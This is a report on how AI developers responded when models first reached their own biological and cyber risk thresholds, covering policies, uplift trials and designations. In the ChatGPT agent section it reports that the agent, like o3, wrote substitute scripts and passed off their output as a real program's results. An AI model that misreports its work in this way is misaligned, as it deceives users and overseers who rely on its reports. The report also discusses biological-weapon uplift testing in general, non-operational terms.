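# How AI developers responded when their models first reached the developers' own risk thresholds

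## What the threshold policies promised and when they were first triggered

In 2023 and 2024, three leading AI developers published policies for handling models that might one day help someone kill large numbers of people. No law required them to do so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework the next May. Each policy centres on a conditional commitment, or if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not.

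A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. By early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for help with biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic kept hacking under review without setting a threshold for it. The policies promised protection against misuse by people with access to the model and against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

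The condition went unmet for about twenty months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models had needed. Over the next sixteen months, OpenAI announced three threshold crossings.

### Why the promises were conditional

Companies writing safety policies in 2023 had to plan for risks that their models did not yet pose but that could emerge quickly, a difficulty Anthropic (2026) described when looking back on its first policy. Language models in 2023 were essentially chat programs; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. Tying safeguards to a measured ability let a company keep building models while they could barely help a would-be attacker. It also committed the company to add safeguards once its models reached that ability, without waiting for a disaster.

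Anthropic (2023) credited the general scheme to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. It also said the aim was to make powerful models safe to use, not to prohibit them.

According to its 2026 account, Anthropic hoped that making launches depend on safeguards would get those safeguards staff and money they might not otherwise receive. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy, and many did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks. Anthropic also expected that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and competitors, and that governments would be ready to coordinate protections by the time models needed ones too costly for a single company to build. The hopes about governments depended on outsiders being able to recognise that a model had crossed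 a threshold, and demonstrating this proved much harder than building new safeguards.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic described the mechanism most fully in the first version of its policy. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks.

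The misuse test depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources. Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks as the comparison and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could point to a rival's dangerous model as proof that its own provided no uplift.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole the weights could probably remove that training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Anthropic would therefore judge a model by its underlying ability, including anything the finished product would refuse to do. Whether the product was safe to release, with its refusals and monitoring, was a separate question. For ASL-3, the company promised that world-class experts would attack the product and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

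A model could also pass a threshold between tests, because it grows more capable during training. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in methods. It aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test would then have grown at most fourfold by the next, which left room for training to continue while staff ran the tests.

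If a test triggered and the security for the higher level was ready, Anthropic would switch that security on and keep training. If it was not ready, the company would pause training and work out whether the alarm was genuine. After a false alarm, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the alarm was genuine, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

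The sixfold buffer was hard to build in practice. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. The company said the lapse posed minimal risk.

By the spring of 2025, Anthropic's procedure relied less on calculation and more on argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm, test the model, show that people with an attacker's resources could not elicit the dangerous ability, and forecast how much the model would soon improve. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having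 crossed it. This precautionary designation does not require a finding that the model is actually dangerous.

### What counted as dangerous in biology

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described a model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to meet both parts of the ASL-3 standard. The deployment part required protections that would hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. The security part required strong protection of the model's weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, though not against state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of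 moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 protections, which the company had not yet defined.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. The company could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the low and medium grades and assessed what a model can do separately from whether its safeguards suffice. In biology and chemistry, a model now reached High if it could give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice was anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance was measured against unlimited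 access to the tools of 2021.

At the High level, OpenAI had to protect a model's weights during development and have safeguards against misuse ready before releasing it outside the company. A model would reach the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to the worst known biological agents, or if it could use connected laboratory equipment to make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. At Critical, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

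The revision also changed some thresholds. In 2023, a model counted as High if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, and as Critical if it enabled anyone at all to make a known weapon. The 2025 wording dropped both clauses.

Google DeepMind simplified its thresholds in the same period. Google DeepMind (2024) had listed two for biology, one for helping non-experts develop known biological threats and another for helping experts develop novel ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had a single threshold, "CBRN uplift 1", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could give someone with few resources significant help with dual-use protocols, leading to a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". (Dual-use protocols are laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful applications.) The company called such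 a threshold a critical capability level. It set a lower "alert threshold" in its tests to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

At CBRN uplift 1, Google recommended security at about level 2 on a five-step scale from RAND, an American research organisation, reasoning that poorly resourced attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Before general release, staff also had to write a safety case arguing that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and a corporate governance body had to accept it.

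Under different labels, the three companies were worried about much the same threat, a person with modest training or resources who wants to cause mass casualties and cannot manage it alone. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, and Google compared its models with using no generative AI at all, so the measured uplift would not shrink as rival models improved. But "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" carry no numbers, so someone at each developer had to decide how much help was too much. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and had to share their decision with the board and a separate trust before a release went ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leadership could accept or reject, under the oversight of a board committee.

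### Pausing as the fallback

The sentence that drew most attention to the first policy, Anthropic's, said that following it implied a commitment to stop building more powerful models, or to hold back their release, if the company's ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

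Given the rest of the procedure, though, the promise to stop looks more like a fallback. Every part of the scheme, from the early tests to the forecasts of future ability, existed to make sure that a company had its safeguards ready in time and would never need to stop. The 2025 version made the order of steps explicit. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 protections in place immediately, it would first look for quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. It would withdraw a released model or delete weights only in what it called the "unlikely event" that these measures failed.

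OpenAI took the same view from the start. Its 2023 framework called a pause in deployment or development "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". Google DeepMind was even less committed. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached the test threshold before the protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. By 2025, Google wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause, and that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

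These policies were designed to result in models being released with new safeguards after crossing a threshold, so such a release is not by itself evidence that a company broke its word. Williams and Freund note that people still disagree about how firm the underlying promise to pause was, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the language that implied it.

### Four ways to hold a model back

News reports tend to call any slowdown a "pause", even though slowdowns can differ greatly. In a release delay, the developer keeps a finished model from users until the safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, someone could still steal the model, the company's staff may still be using it, and the company can continue training its successor.

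A restricted release gives only selected users access to a model. Anthropic provided for this in 2023, calling it "tiered access", and gave the example of vetted cancer researchers using biological abilities that would be too dangerous to offer the public. OpenAI's first framework counted limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard in itself. Restricting a release mattered more under Google's 2025 framework, which required an approved safety case only before "general availability", defined as public release without significant restrictions on users or uses. A limited preview would not have needed that approval.

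Anthropic's 2025 policy tied training pauses to the risk of theft, not misuse. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and the company did not yet meet it, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability, and would stop any training run whose model reached the same ability. It could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the misuse protections were unfinished. This distinction makes sense because model weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, while filters on a product aren't needed until there is a product.

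The broadest measure is a halt to development. In 2023 OpenAI had defined development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology", which covers far more than a single training run, and had exempted work that makes a model safer. Its 2025 framework required a halt at every Critical threshold until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". In April 2025 no such standard existed. OpenAI said it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Taken literally, the halt would apply if a model reached Critical before the company had decided what Critical safeguards were. Once it had decided, the general duty to have sufficient safeguards during development would apply instead.

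A developer can also stop part of the work. Muncaster (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some development of its Astra model because of security concerns.

### The first crossings

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying at the release that it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required them. OpenAI had warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach High, and it applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The rating was for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming.

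OpenAI concluded in early August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than a month later, it confirmed the Critical designation, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. It released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

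Claude Mythos Preview appears in the table for contrast. Anthropic limited access to it because of its hacking abilities, even though the company's policy had no formal threshold for them.

| Date | Model | Developer | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | CBRN-3, as a precaution | Released under ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | High, biology | Released with added safeguards |
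| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Released with added safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | None (not a threshold designation) | Restricted release |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Development partly paused, then released with added safeguards |

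## How developers decided that a biological threshold could no longer be ruled out

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, because the companies could no longer show that the models were safely below the biological threshold. These were the first two biological designations, and neither company based its decision on a finding that its model had reached the threshold. Both published enough of their testing for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning.

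### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced the same question a few months earlier with Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, and had judged it far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for the ordinary ASL-2 protections. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and the company expected its next models to be near the threshold or past it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections working in advance and to get practice in running them.

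So Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3 protections before it finished assessing Opus 4. It still had to use the tests to confirm that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and to determine whether ASL-3 was a requirement or a precaution.

The results appear in the Claude 4 system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Although the CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, Anthropic ran its own tests only on biology. For chemical risks, it drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results. Where possible, testers used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

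The test closest to the threshold's wording was a trial in which people planned a biological attack on paper. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

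The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported margins of 11 to 13 percentage points on these averages. Dividing each model group's score by the control group's gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53×.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5× or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which Anthropic decided was too close to 2.8× to rule out the need for ASL-3. The company also noted that every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

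The control group scored so well that the upper level was effectively out of reach, so the trial could clear a model but could not show that it was dangerous. If 100% is a perfect score, flawless plans would have beaten the control average of 25% by only a factor of four, a gain of 0.75.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
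| First virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |

In the virology tasks, the model worked alone, using software tools to go through the design steps and laboratory protocols for obtaining a pathogen. Opus 4 passed the upper level on one task and fell in the middle zone on the other. Most of its improvement was in designing genetic sequences.

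Scores on other tests had barely changed or were no longer informative. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 18, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult laboratory questions with images, Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1%, so another high score could not distinguish the new model from one that Anthropic had cleared. The problem is widespread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

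Outside experts' judgments became more important. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models about weapons development and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found that both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some other testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. These were expert impressions, with no pass mark.

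Deloitte thought Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7, and its planning uplift was well under 2.8×. Anthropic left it at ASL-2. But Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the level that would rule ASL-3 in, but its policy required evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold, which is harder to provide. The planning trial had also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision. That seems reasonable given the overall pattern of results, though no single test was enough to separate Sonnet 4 from Opus 4.

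### ChatGPT agent and the comparison with o3

OpenAI's decision two months later was based on smaller differences. ChatGPT agent added a web browser and other tools to a model related to o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High designation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes biology tests run by the company and by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
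|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Above the human average of 40% | No higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Below the median expert's 42% | Higher |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Between 63% and 80%, two expert baselines | In the same range |
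| Ten literature-search questions chosen by SecureBio | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average |

SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level, except that it did better on tasks that reward finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent was better at identifying the easiest ways to cause the most harm. It also got partway through a task on obtaining a pathogen, past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On another task, it could not install a biological design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as the program's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

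The agent's clearest gain over o3 appears to be in literature search, on ten questions that SecureBio chose partly because o3 usually got them wrong. Questions chosen this way are useful for testing whether browsing lets the agent answer anything new, but they are a poor measure of how much better it is overall. The agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which were chosen on the same principle.

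OpenAI published no trial with novices, even though its High threshold is defined by what a novice could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI instead gave seven biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent and asked how much it would help different users. They expected it to help most with graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They worried more about a resourceful, persistent novice. These opinions are useful, but they don't measure how much the agent helps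 novices.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It explained the High designation by saying that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and that each new model added a little capability, so a model could eventually cross the threshold without any single increase looking decisive.

If the agent might be over the threshold, o3 might have been over it too, because the two models performed similarly. OpenAI had released o3 without the High safeguards. The company published expert baselines for its biology tests but no score at which a model would count as High, so outsiders cannot check whether the agent passed a cutoff that o3 did not.

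OpenAI's decision to designate ChatGPT agent but not o3 is partly defensible. When ability rises gradually, any cut-off will separate two models that are nearly alike, and the agent's gains were in the kind of research an attacker might delegate to it. OpenAI also had little reason to withhold a precaution just because it would have been justified one model earlier. These points support designating ChatGPT agent, but they don't explain why OpenAI didn't designate o3.

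OpenAI's next designation relied less on evidence. In August 2025, it released GPT-5 and treated the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High, again without definitive evidence and with the model still "on the cusp". This time the main reason was to keep the organisation ready for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 41.4%, compared with 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts. On OpenAI's own new test of faulty laboratory protocols, it beat o3 by one percentage point.

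So OpenAI applied the label to a model that was no better at biology than o3, which had never received it. By OpenAI's reasoning, GPT-5's successors would also receive the label, even without a test showing that each had crossed the threshold. Anthropic likewise extended its ASL-3 designation to later versions of Claude Opus 4.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

An assessment of this kind may show that a model is below the threshold, that it has reached it, or neither. For its virology tasks, Anthropic set one score to rule ASL-3 out and a higher one to rule it in, with results in between left undecided. A precautionary designation treats undecided models as if they had reached the threshold, which is sensible for deciding on safeguards. It also means that a developer may announce "we cannot rule it out" about a model that gives an attacker almost no help.

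Whether a company concludes that it "cannot rule out" a threshold depends on whether it has to prove safety or danger. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that its model was safe, so a weak test would tend to lead to more protection. If the company instead had to prove danger before acting, the same test would tend to lead to less.

Small trials are likely to leave the question open. Suppose ten people try to plan an attack using only the internet, and two produce a workable plan. Another ten have a model's help, and five succeed. The measured uplift is 2.5×. One more success in the internet group would have made it 1.7×, the figure that helped clear Sonnet 4, and one fewer would have made it 5×, Anthropic's level for significant added risk. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.6× to 10×, so the model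 could be useless to an attacker or extremely dangerous.

More participants would lower the upper end of that interval, but perhaps not enough. At the same success rates, it would take about 40 people in each group to bring it down to 5×, and about 1,500 to bring it down to 2.8×.

Anthropic's graded scores carry more information than a count of successes, so its trial was less uncertain than this. Even so, shifting the control and Opus 4 averages in opposite directions by their reported uncertainty of 13 points gives ratios from 1.3× to 6.3×. That is a crude worst case, but it helps explain why the company did not treat 2.53× as safely under 2.8×.

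### The laboratory trial

A larger planning trial would still have tested only planning. Making a biological agent also takes physical skills, and biologists often stress the importance of tacit knowledge, which people learn through lab work and rarely write down. If novices cannot overcome their lack of it, a better plan may not help them much.

Anthropic had looked into this before Opus 4. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but it could not conclude much from eight participants and fairly basic tasks. Even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had thought. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study through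 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. The available models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial covered the models whose status was in dispute.

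Three core tasks stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and use such pieces to produce a type of virus that carries genes into cells. They had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That gap just missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended nearly every session. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

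Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They interpreted this as a modest benefit. Even the top of the range is below the 2.8× that Anthropic had called acceptable in its planning trial, although the comparison is loose. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate exercises.

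The main result is weaker than would be expected from a trial of 153 people, because so few of them succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result still surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median guess was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists were furthest off. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median estimate for 2028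 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Many respondents therefore took the trial as mild evidence that current models were less dangerous than the benchmarks suggested.

### Why the later evidence did not settle the matter

A reanalysis published in November 2026 makes it harder to conclude from the trial that the need for tacit knowledge protects against AI-assisted novices. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task, which began with choosing the right fragments from a set of 17. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct fragments, and only 12 of them produced the right DNA. On those figures, nearly four in five failed at the lab work after requesting the correct fragments.

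Many of the 56, however, had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right fragments and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the apparent rate. Choosing fragments is a purely computational step, and the models had often given bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They cannot show that the people who chose wrongly would have succeeded with better advice, but the limitations of the mid-2025 models were clearly part of the barrier.

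Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and several contributors to the reanalysis are affiliated with SecureBio, so the two pieces are not entirely independent. Any such argument still has to account for the low success rates in both groups of the trial, where participants mostly failed even with full access to a laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

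Studies of computer-based work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which concludes that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The 4.16× on questions and the 1.4× at the bench measure different things, and no one has worked out how to combine them into the chance of an attack.

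Planning trials have not produced consistent results either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial at Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to meet entry requirements. In biology, for example, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with a model from the start, a second without one, and a third planned without a model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

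Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They confirmed none in biology, the domain in which Anthropic and OpenAI had made their designations. This does not refute Anthropic's 2.53× figure, since the two trials differed in their participants and grading, but it shows how much a finding of material uplift depends on choices about who counts as a novice, what counts as a plan and how large a difference counts as material. The thresholds' wording left those choices open, and companies made them separately.

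### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic was calling this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Slower studies, including the laboratory trial, had produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

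The timing problem arises partly because laboratory work is slow. In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors noted that AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. A company deciding whether to release a new model therefore has to extrapolate from a trial of older models.

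Early designation makes sense under these conditions. Safeguards such as the filters on Opus 4 take months to build, and the lessons METR published include having tested safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Unneeded safeguards waste some computing power and block some legitimate scientific questions, but a dangerous model without them could contribute to a pandemic. The precaution was also reversible, because Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

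Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors, but it has since acknowledged that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. A sceptical official can point to a trial in which four out of 77 people finished the laboratory tasks with AI and five out of 76 finished without it. Anthropic can correctly answer that the trial was too small and the models are now better. Those are reasons to distrust a reassuring result, but they don't show that the models are dangerous.

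Designating models by default makes the label less informative. OpenAI labelled GPT-5 as High mainly for organisational readiness, so outsiders can learn from the label which safeguards are switched on, but very little about the model. If a later model really can help a novice build a working weapon, it will carry the same label, and its announcement will sound much like the earlier ones. Google DeepMind's separate alert thresholds at least distinguish a model that is approaching the risk threshold from one that has reached it.

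Precautions are easiest to justify when they are not burdensome. "We cannot rule it out" was reason enough for filters and tighter security, which Anthropic could manage by itself. It would be a much weaker reason for a long pause in training, and weaker still for asking competitors to join one, and nothing published so far on biology is strong enough to justify either. The lessons published by METR include a proposal for laboratory trials about every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep using quick tests for individual releases and tighten their safeguards if a trial found something worrying. This would work only if the company still controlled the model when the results arrived, because a developer cannot tighten safeguards on a model after publishing its weights.

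## Warning levels and thresholds that developers judged not yet reached

Developers test each major model against several thresholds and usually conclude that it has not reached them. These conclusions matter as much as findings that a model has crossed a threshold, because the company making the judgment also bears the consequences. It can launch the model if it finds that no threshold has been crossed, but otherwise it has to build safeguards, justify them and perhaps delay a product. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests, and may not know how close the model came to a threshold.

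A developer's judgment can be right despite the conflict of interest. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI treated models as over the threshold when they might well have been under it, but the safeguards were ready or nearly ready by then. A company's judgment is under more pressure when the next level requires protections that are expensive or that nobody has designed yet.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

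Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google wrote that most responses would centre on safeguards, but that a response may include changing the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable way to fix a threshold that triggers alerts too early, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by resetting the threshold.

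Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google's warning level for hacking. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that works through several ideas in parallel, which also reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model provided uplift at some stages of some routes to harm, and the company needed to study it further to decide whether it had reached the critical level.

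Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards and an internal safety case for them. It was already protecting its model weights at the level its framework recommended for a model past the threshold. So Google had done most of what crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it.

Three months later, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but that later analysis had confirmed the model had not. Anthropic and OpenAI had been similarly uncertain when they made their precautionary designations. Google gave its conclusion in a single sentence and did not include the analysis behind it.

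The company had also changed the threshold in the meantime. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced "sharpened" definitions to identify the threats needing the strictest governance. Under the old biology threshold, the test was whether a model substantially increased a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. The new threshold covers people with low to medium resources, and the test is whether the model's help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

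The new wording is broader in one respect, since it includes better-resourced people. But it also replaces an assessment of what someone could do with an estimate of expected harm, which depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Google acknowledges that such estimates are highly uncertain, so the new wording leaves more to judgment.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology under the new framework, and the tests partly support that result. The model improved on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, but not significantly on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts who tried to get help with weapons from the model found that it mainly saved time. Outside testers reported that people with less technical training benefited little from it and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial of novices,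 apparently the one that Hong and colleagues later published.

Google changed the definition of its alert threshold at the same time as the model, and reported Gemini 3 Pro's biology result only under the new definition. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model would have reached the old alert threshold. This had little practical effect because Google kept its biology safeguards on as a precaution.

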